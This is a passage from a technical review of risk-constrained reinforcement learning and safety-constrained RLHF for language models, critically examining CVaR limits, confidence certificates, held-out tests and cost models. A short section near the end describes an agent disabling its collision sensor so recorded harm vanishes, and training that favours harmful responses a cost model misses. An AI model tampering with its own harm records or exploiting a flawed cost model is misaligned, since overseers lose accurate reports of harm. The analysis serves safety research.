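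The protection also applies only to the mean. If injuries on Route B are twice as likely as estimated, CVaR itself doubles from 20 to 40. A designer who wants the tail limit to hold despite such errors needs a robust limit on CVaR, as in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024), which takes the highest CVaR over a set of transition models. In the simplest case, any outcome may be up to k times as likely as estimated. This factor multiplies the factor of 1/α already allowed by CVaR, so the worst-case CVaR at level α is the ordinary CVaR at level α/k. For Route B with k = 2, this is the CVaR at level 0.025, which is 40.

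*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends the result to sequential decisions. An adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step, but the product of the multipliers along any course of events may not exceed 1/α. At α = 0.05, the adversary can make one transition 20 times as likely, or one transition four times and a later one five times as likely. CVaR equals the expected cost under the worst such changes. This is much less pessimistic than a rectangular set, in which the worst can happen at every step. According to Chow and colleagues, rectangular sets correspond to nested risk measures, which explains why caution builds up in both. Hau, Delage and colleagues later showed that planning algorithms of the kind Chow and colleagues use can miss the best policy, but the equivalence does not depend on the algorithm, because it holds for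 any fixed policy.

An agent can apply the same idea to its uncertainty about models. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives each possible transition model a prior probability and takes the CVaR of the return over both the models and the outcomes. The adversary can then multiply the probabilities of bad models and of bad outcomes within each model, with the same cap of 1/α on the product of the two factors. It still cannot make a model possible if its prior probability is zero.

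### Bellman distributional certificates

Lu and Yi's method for chance constraints does allow for outcomes that the agent has never seen. It has four steps.

1. **Estimate the transitions.** For each pair of state and action, a simulator draws n next states, and the learner records their frequencies, P̂.

2. **Build a confidence set for each pair.** The set contains every distribution p that is close enough to P̂:

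Σ P̂(s′) ln(P̂(s′) / p(s′)) ≤ [(m − 1) ln(n + 1) + ln(SA/ζ)] / n

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p fits the observed frequencies. On the right, m is the largest number of possible next states, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ζ is the permitted chance that at least one set excludes the true distribution. A next state that never occurred in the samples adds nothing to the sum directly, so p can give it some probability. In the power-grid experiment, with 880 state–action pairs, m = 4, ζ = 0.05 and 1,500 samples per pair, that probability could be as high as about 2.1%. This is about ten times the 3/n that suffices for a single event, mainly because each set has to cover a whole distribution of next states, and to a lesser extent because all 880 sets have to be right at once.

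3. **Calculate the worst violation probability.** The learner fills in the same table of states, remaining budgets and time steps as when the probabilities are known, working backwards from the end of the run. At each entry, it now uses the distribution in the confidence set that makes a violation most likely:

q̄(s, b, t) = max over p of Σ p(s′) q̄(s′, b − c, t + 1)

4. **Choose a policy.** The planner looks for the highest estimated return among policies whose worst-case violation probability is below the tolerance by a small margin. If there are none, the algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED" instead of a policy.

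For example, the robot with three crossings goes over budget under its best policy only if it injures someone at both of the first two crossings. If a fast crossing injures someone with probability 0.2, this happens with probability 0.04, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. But if the confidence set allows probabilities up to 0.25, the worst-case probability of going over budget is 0.25 after one injury and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 at the start. This is above the tolerance, so the robot has to reject the policy. If more data lower the top of the range to 0.22, the worst-case probability at the start falls to 0.0484, and the policy passes as long as the margin in step 4 is smaller than 0.0016.

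The sets cover the transition probabilities, not particular policies, so if they contain the true probabilities, the bounds calculated from them hold for every policy at once. The agent can then search any number of policies without suffering from the optimizer's curse.

### Why a small margin needs so much data

Lu and Yi prove that the algorithm succeeds with high probability if the total number of samples is at least

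constant × mSA × [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)] × logarithmic factors

Success means that the policy satisfies the true chance constraint and that its return is within ε of that of the best policy whose violation probability is at least ρ below the tolerance. Any shortfall of the planner adds to ε, and the best policy must meet the margin ρ after rounding. The first term is the amount of data needed to estimate returns, and the second is the amount needed to establish safety.

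Both terms involve inverse squares for the same reason. When two probabilities differ by a small gap g, the divergence between them is proportional to g², and the divergence that the confidence set allows shrinks roughly as 1/n. The smallest gap that the data can rule out therefore shrinks as 1/√n. In the three-crossing example, suppose a fast crossing is the only uncertain action and its observed injury rate is exactly 0.2. Bringing the top of the range down to 0.25 takes about 1,500 samples, and bringing it down to 0.22 takes about 10,300, so a gap 2.5 times smaller needs about seven times as much data.

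Lu and Yi show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case by constructing a problem in which each state has one safe action among others that are only slightly more dangerous. Each sample gives so little information about which action is safe that any algorithm needs nearly as much data.

The guarantee has two main assumptions. First, every action must have at most m possible next states, and the learner must know m in advance, though not which states they are. This excludes a robot whose next position could be any of thousands of points. Second, the learner needs a planner that can solve step 4, and the proof does not limit how long that takes. Even with known, deterministic transitions, finding the best policy that does not randomize is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. The proof of hardness uses the knapsack problem, with value as reward and weight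 as cost.

In experiments, the method needed many samples before it returned a policy. On an artificial problem with eight decision states and a tolerance of 0.13, it returned no policy with 500 or 1,000 samples per state-action pair, a policy in 30 of 150 trials with 2,000, and a policy in every trial with more. All the returned policies were safe. With eight million samples per pair, the average return was 4.400, compared with 4.404 for the best safe policy of the same kind. In the power-grid experiment, the method returned no policy in any trial with 1,000 samples per pair or fewer, but it returned one in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 per pair, or 1.3 million in total. A comparison method that limited expected cost, using the same confidence sets, returned no policy even with 10,000 samples per pair. Both problems are tiny by the standards of modern reinforcement learning, and the method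 needs a separate batch of samples for every state-action pair.

### Listening to the cautious theory

A different approach compares whole theories of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a check that runs before each action and blocks it if the probability of harm may be too high. Each theory starts with a prior probability. Its posterior probability is proportional to that prior times the probability of the observed data under the theory. Each theory also predicts how likely the proposed action is to cause harm.

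Averaging these predictions would let a large group of wrong theories outweigh the true one. Using the highest prediction would be safe, but some far-fetched theory will predict serious harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues instead multiply each theory's predicted harm by its posterior probability, pick the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's prediction as the bound. The table gives an invented example.

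| Theory | Predicted harm | Early posterior | Product | Later posterior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.007 | 0.94 | **0.0094** |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | **0.045** | 0.01 | 0.0090 |

Early on, theory 3 has the largest product, so the bound is 0.90 and the check blocks the action. The average prediction is 0.077, so a check that used the average with a threshold of 0.10 would allow it. After more data, theory 1 has the largest product and the bound falls to 0.01.

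If the data are independent draws from the true theory, that theory's posterior almost surely approaches 1, so from some point on no other theory has a higher one. If a different theory is chosen after that point, its product of posterior and predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its posterior is no larger, its predicted harm must be at least as high as the true probability. The proof does not show when that point comes. If theory 3 is true and the later posteriors come from a misleading stretch of data, the true probability of harm is 90 times the bound of 0.01.

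An agent's choices determine what it observes, so its data are not independent, and the posterior probability of the true theory may never approach 1. That probability is still unlikely to fall far. Its inverse does not rise on average, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below a twentieth of the prior is at most 5%.

The simplest bound that follows divides the largest product by a twentieth of the true theory's prior. With equal priors of one third, the early figures give 0.045/0.0167 = 2.7, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. A better method ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a set fraction of the sum of its own posterior and those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. It holds at every step with probability at least 95% if the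 set fraction is less than a twentieth of the true theory's prior, here 1.67%. With the early posteriors, all three theories remain and the bound is 0.90. With the later ones, theory 3 drops out and the bound falls to 0.10, ten times the result for independent data.

Every version requires the true theory to have a nonzero prior. If that prior is small, the agent has to keep less plausible theories. If the true theory is missing, then with independent data the posterior concentrates on the theories that fit the observations best, and these may still be badly wrong about harm.

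### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these checks on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, using 1,024 theories about which arms pay well. The machine explodes if a single payment is above a threshold, so the agent's reward conflicts with safety. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the check rejects every arm.

In 10,000 episodes per setting, the check for dependent data rejected almost everything when it kept many theories, which led to few explosions and little reward, and it allowed frequent explosions when it kept few. At intermediate settings, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee for required shares above about 0.001, which included most of the useful settings. When the check kept few theories, it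 usually underestimated the harm of arms with a true probability of 0.5. The check for independent data was as conservative as the most cautious settings of the dependent-data check, although its assumptions did not hold here.

One comparison used the true probabilities, which no real agent would have. Even then, explosions were common when the check allowed each pull up to a 0.10 probability of explosion, because 25 pulls at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

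### Testing on held-out data

A designer can also do without a model of the world and test the finished policy. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed a general way to do this, the Seldonian framework, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues used it to fine-tune language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). In their description, the algorithm splits its data in two, uses the first part to choose a candidate policy, and uses the second to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

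The upper bound usually comes from Student's t-test:

average cost + t × s/√n

Here n is the number of held-out episodes, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence. If the average is 20 and s is 60, the bound is 24.95 with 400 episodes and 25.7 with 300, so under a budget of 25 the same candidate passes with 400 episodes and fails with 300. A policy that looked barely acceptable on the first part of the data will often fail on the held-out episodes, so the algorithm chooses its candidate under a stricter limit.

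The framework guarantees that the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with at most a probability the designer chooses, such as 5%. The held-out data played no part in choosing the candidate, so the search doesn't bias the test. But if a developer trains a new candidate after each failed test, the guarantee covers each test and not the whole series. If 20 unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

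The t-test also assumes that the average cost is roughly normally distributed, which is badly wrong for rare injuries. If a hundred deliveries by Route B injure nobody, the average and the standard deviation are both zero, so the "95%" upper bound on the mean cost is also zero, although the true mean is 1. Chittepu and colleagues mention an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known maximum cost. If that maximum is 100, it would take about 15,000 deliveries without an injury to show that the mean is at most 1.

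The same kind of test works for a chance constraint. Lu and Yi trained a second agent without estimating transitions, then tested one of its policies on 602,267 new runs. The violation rate was 12.62%, which was still within the 13% tolerance after a margin of 0.175 percentage points was added. The true probability was 12.60%. The test needed that many runs because its margin was so small.

### Refusals and remaining errors

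| Method | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Robust constraint | the limit holds for every model in the set | the set contains the true model |
| CVaR limit | the mean is within budget if no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as estimated | no possible outcome has an estimated probability of zero |
| Bellman certificate | with high confidence, the policy meets the chance constraint | the states and costs are right, and m is large enough |
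| Cautious theory | with high confidence, the bound is never below an action's true probability of harm | the true theory has a large enough prior |
| Held-out test | an unsafe policy is unlikely to pass | conditions in use match those in the test |

All five methods forbid some safe actions. The certificates and the held-out test do not give approval when there is too little data, while the cautious theory can block an action because of one implausible but alarming prediction. Chittepu and colleagues treat "No Solution Found" as safe by definition and leave the developer to decide what to do next, such as going back to an earlier model. That works if the earlier model is safe, but it doesn't help when the system must act immediately, as when a car has to either brake or swerve.

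The upper bounds are also unsuitable as exposure costs. Exposure adds up to the expected number of injuries only if the probabilities are right on average, and these methods are designed to overstate them.

None of the methods corrects a wrong definition of harm. If the cost function penalizes speeding but not blocking a fire exit, a policy that blocks the exit on every run can pass every test with a cost of zero. The method of Bengio and colleagues comes closest to correcting this, because its theories can interpret a safety rule written in ordinary language differently. The cautious bound then accounts for the stricter interpretations while they remain plausible, but the right interpretation has to be among those the theories include.

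A missing hypothesis is a problem for every method that relies on a model. The confidence sets in the certificates allow for unseen transitions between listed states, but not for unlisted states. The held-out test needs no hypotheses, but a test run in summer can't measure the risk from ice.

Tampering is harder still, because these methods learn about harm from records. If a robot disables its collision sensor, its held-out episodes will show no collisions. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts actual harm with one that predicts recorded harm. While the recording works, the theories make the same predictions, so no data can distinguish them. If the recording fails, the wrong theory fits the data better, because the agent observes recorded harm rather than actual harm. If the required share is small enough, the cautious method very probably keeps both theories until the first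 failure. An agent using this method could therefore avoid that failure, but only if the true theory counts tampering itself as harm.

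## Risk constraints in the training of language models

In the robot experiments, a simulator records the costs. A language model only produces text, and any injury happens later and elsewhere, so researchers train a second model to score how harmful each response is and use the scores as costs. The prompt is the state, the language model is the policy, and a single response usually counts as a whole episode.

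### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to fine-tune language models. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses with a high predicted reward. Raters who give a single overall verdict have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge the two separately.

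Their raters first labelled each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher than a refusal for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which describes a later dataset, reports better results for both qualities when they are rated separately.

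The cost model gives each response y to a prompt x a score C(x, y). Training fits the scores to the rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(raters rank y₁ as more harmful than y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(x, y₂) − C(x, y₁)))

Raters should pick y₁ as the more harmful response 73% of the time if it scores 1 higher than y₂, and 95% of the time if it scores 3 higher. Training also pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so the safety labels set the zero point. The reward model applies the same formula to the helpfulness rankings.

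Dai and colleagues started from the requirement that C(x, y) be at most 0 for every prompt and every response. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the mean:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ *d*

Both expectations are over the training prompts and the model's responses to them. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. Because the limit applies to the mean score, it does not control the probability of harmful responses, although Dai and colleagues present it as a way to do so. Markov's inequality does not give a bound on that probability, because these scores are often negative.

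The 2023 experiments used Alpaca-7B, which was small for a language model even at the time. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected new ratings, retrained both scoring models and fine-tuned the language model. From the second round on, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and more harmless than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a set of rated answers that later studies also used. It shows that this kind of training lowered the cost scores of Alpaca-7B's answers to provocative prompts.

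### How safe answers offset harmful ones

Suppose one prompt in ten is a dangerous request, and the budget is 0.

| Model | Score on ordinary prompts | Score on dangerous prompts | Mean | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses dangerous requests | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Complies | −1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Complies, extra careful elsewhere | −2 | 10 | −0.8 | 10% |

The model in the last row gives the same harmful answers as the one above it. It passes because its answers to ordinary prompts, which were already harmless, now score even lower. A developer could get this result by teaching the model to add safety reminders to recipes, which would not help the victims of the harmful answers. The robot that drew lots also lowered its average with safe deliveries, but no delivery could score below zero.

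One remedy is to replace negative scores with zero before averaging. Both complying models then have a mean of 1, and Markov's inequality applies again.

The mean also depends on the mix of prompts. If dangerous requests rose to 20% of the total, the last model's mean would rise from −0.8 to 0.4, and the model would fail even though its answers had not changed. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix in every round, so their limit applies to a mix they chose, which may differ from what real users ask.

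### Confidence in the mean

Chittepu and colleagues apply Seldonian testing to language models in a method called HC-RLHF, which keeps the limit on expected cost and adds a test on held-out prompts. Its guarantee allows a chosen failure rate, for example 10%, which is a probability over the data used for training and testing. At that rate, if many developers each ran the procedure on fresh data, no more than about one in ten would end up with a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit.

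That is very different from a 10% limit on the probability that a response is harmful or that a user is harmed. In a test on 4,000 prompts, the extra careful model from the table would have an upper bound of about −0.7 on its mean cost and would pass almost every time. The result would be correct, because the model's mean cost is below zero, but one answer in ten would still be harmful. A larger test would only make the developer more certain about the mean.

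Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, they ran the procedure 30 times with the smallest model, on resampled sets of 1,000 training examples, and no run returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, this result would put a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the permitted 10%. However, resampled data are not fully independent. Every candidate model also passed the held-out test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

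In another experiment, they tried five budgets, using 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF met all five budgets and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but they ran each method only once per budget. They also had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's less harmful in 29%. It judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's more helpful in 30%.

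As with any held-out test, the guarantee lapses if conditions change, and the researchers acknowledge that people may reword harmful requests to evade detection.

### Training on the worst responses

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object to Safe RLHF because good responses can offset bad ones. They instead use CVaR as the objective, with a single reward model and no budget to constrain it. In each round, the language model answers a batch of prompts, and the algorithm updates the model using some of the answers. Early in training it uses the whole batch, so that the model also learns from good answers, and it then gradually narrows to the fraction α with the lowest reward.

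They tested the method on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and other texts without toxic language. The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, over three training runs. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 1.69 | 2.06 |
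| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The risk-averse method also did better on film reviews in a single run with the larger GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. But these scores average the responses to the worst prompts rather than measuring the worst responses, so a vile answer to a friendly prompt would not affect them. The researchers varied α from 0.2 to 0.4, values that cover a large share of responses and not just rare disasters.

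A developer who wants a different α has to train a new model. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) avoid this by training one model that takes α as an input. A small network uses α to mix five sets of additional parameters, which increase the size of the model by about 1%. In the main experiments, they trained Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, at five values of α and tested it at four values in between. The table gives results for two of those four values on a task about harmful requests. The score is the average harmlessness of the worst fraction α of responses, over five training runs.

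| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained only for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained only for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| One model for every α | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| A separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 |

Training on an objective close to the mean produced a much worse tail, which supports the case for CVaR. But the model trained for α = 0.1 did almost as well at α = 0.8 as the model trained for that level, so there was little reason to adjust α on this task. The score measures only harmlessness, and a model that refused every request might do well on it. A trade-off would be more likely to appear if the score also measured helpfulness.

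The two CVaR methods also define the tail differently. Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst answers from a whole batch, so their tail covers prompts and responses together. Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt, then average over prompts. Suppose there are ten equally common prompts, a harmful response costs 10 and a harmless one costs 0. With α = 0.1, the two calculations give:

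| Harmful responses | CVaR over everything | CVaR per prompt, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Always on one prompt, never on the others | 10 | 1 |
| One time in ten on every prompt | 10 | 10 |

In both rows, a tenth of all responses are harmful. The first model gives a harmful answer to everyone who sends the bad prompt, but averaging over prompts makes it look ten times better than the second. Liu and colleagues criticize limits on expected cost because safe responses can offset harmful ones, but their own objective still lets good results on some prompts offset bad results on others.

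### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed budget with a comparison to a reference model, normally the language model before reinforcement learning. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which can be checked by sorting each model's costs from lowest to highest and comparing them rank by rank. If the new model's cost is at or below the reference model's at every rank, then neither its mean cost nor its CVaR at any α is higher.

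The constraint in RAD is weaker than this. It adds up the improvements and requires the total to be at least κ:

∫ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

Here Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, and w(q) is the weight on that quantile. The weights determine the spectral risk measure, such as the mean (equal weights) or CVaR.

The constraint ignores quantiles at which the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0 for 90% of responses and 10 for the rest, while the new model's are −20 and 50 in the same proportions. With equal weights, the total improvement is 0.9 × 20 = 18. This satisfies the constraint with κ = 10, the value used in the experiments, even though the harmful responses now score 50 instead of 10. Putting all the weight on the top tenth of costs would rule the new model out. The paper proves that the chosen risk measure falls by at least κ if no quantile gets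 worse. It states that losses at the worse quantiles typically shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint does not ensure this.

The probability is again over prompts and responses together, so the comparison ignores which prompt led to which cost. If a new model stops helping poisoners and starts helping arsonists, its cost distribution may be identical to the reference model's, although different people are in danger. The reference model is therefore not a baseline in the sense of counterfactual harm, which compares outcomes for the same person.

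The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven sets of weights. They measured the share of responses that the cost model rated safe, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare responses to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, which were not used in training.

| Method | Rated safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 12% | 68% |
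| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34% | 29% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 25% | 26% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28% | 20% |

The paper describes RAD as consistently producing more safe responses than Safe RLHF, but two of the seven versions produced fewer on average. The evidence is strongest for the power and exponential versions, which did better than Safe RLHF on both measures and were about as helpful. The CVaR version reduced the tail but had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF and was less helpful. The VaR version had the lowest share of safe responses of the seven, yet it beat Safe RLHF more often than not when judged by GPT-4o-mini. This may be due to chance, since its results varied by about ten percentage points between runs, or the cost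 model and GPT-4o-mini may rate harm differently.

### What a cost score measures

Raters see only the text of a response, not whether the user acted on it or whether anyone was hurt, so their rankings don't measure how likely or how severe an injury is. The difference between two responses' scores reflects how consistently raters rank one as more harmful than the other. Nearly all raters will rank an insult as more harmful than a polite reply, so the difference will be large. They may split evenly over two recipes for poison, in which case the difference will be zero even if one recipe would kill far more people.

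A chance constraint on P(*C* > 0) depends only on whether each score is above zero, which is what the safety labels are meant to indicate. The mean and CVaR also depend on how large the scores are, so a CVaR limit on these scores mostly reflects agreement among raters, not severity.

Even the zero point of the cost scores can be arbitrary. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, without the safety labels. The model would fit these comparisons equally well if 5 were added to every score for one prompt, so the comparisons cannot determine whether the mean score over all prompts is below zero. The scores may still be sensible, because one network has to score every prompt, but the high-confidence guarantee applies to their mean, whatever the zero point is.

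The scores resemble an exposure cost in that a model incurs a cost for explaining how to make a poison even if nobody follows the instructions. But the cost is not proportional to the chance that somebody will, and it does not indicate whether the user, someone the user wants to hurt, or nobody is in danger.

### When the cost model is wrong

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors in Safe RLHF's cost model. When a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, the cost model rates a response recommending a locksmith as unsafe. It also rates a refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contains the words "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors to sensitivity to keywords and the large number of comparisons. Five responses to one prompt provide five safety labels but ten comparisons, and comparing two safe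 responses raises the score of the slightly less safe one. Pandit and colleagues, who developed a rival method, selected these examples, so the examples show that such errors occur but not how common they are.

They instead train a classifier on safety labels alone, and report that it agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so very safe answers can no longer score below zero and cancel out harmful ones. Although they use the word "certifiable", their guarantee still covers only the mean.

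A classifier with 92% accuracy may be good enough for estimating the mean but poor for estimating the tail. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier is right 92% of the time about both harmful and harmless responses. Out of 1,000 responses, it flags about 81, of which only about one is harmful. The worst 5% are the 50 responses it scores as most harmful, and at least 49 of them are harmless. A perfect classifier would score those 49 near zero, so they would hardly affect CVaR. Because this classifier gives them high scores, training would mainly teach the language model to avoid whatever triggers false alarms.

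If the cost model rates a harmful response as safe, that response drops out of the tail and the estimated CVaR is too low. Training can make this worse by favouring harmful responses that earn a high reward and that the cost model misses, much as a search over many policies favours those whose risk is underestimated. HC-RLHF's held-out test would not reveal the problem, because it scores the responses to new prompts with the same cost model.

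Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are imperfect substitutes for human judgement. As a check, they used a separate language model to rate safety, and its ratings were slightly higher for the models trained for a single α, broadly in line with the original scores. For future work, they suggest that human evaluators could score several responses to each prompt and average the worst scores.

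### Use in deployed assistants

None of these studies reports that a developer trained a deployed assistant under a limit on expected cost, the probability of harm or CVaR. Their experiments used research models with at most a few billion parameters, except for some additional tests on an 8-billion-parameter model. In the HC-RLHF paper, Chittepu and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 (2023) as an example of combining separate helpfulness and safety scores by a rule of thumb, but elsewhere they list it among systems that use the safety score as a constraint. Neither description shows that Llama 2 met any particular limit on risk.

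Rare harms would be difficult to control at the scale of a popular assistant. If it writes ten million responses a day and one in 100,000 is seriously harmful, it produces 100 seriously harmful responses a day. At α = 0.1, the smallest value that Liu and colleagues trained for, the tail would contain a million responses, and those 100 would hardly affect its average. Isolating them would require an α of 0.00001, and the algorithm would have to generate an average of 100,000 responses to find one that is seriously harmful.

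Liu and colleagues give no rule for choosing α in a particular application. They warn that a user who can set α could raise it to make the model less cautious. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend that developers restrict α to a tested range, log the values chosen, and add separate safety filters and human oversight.
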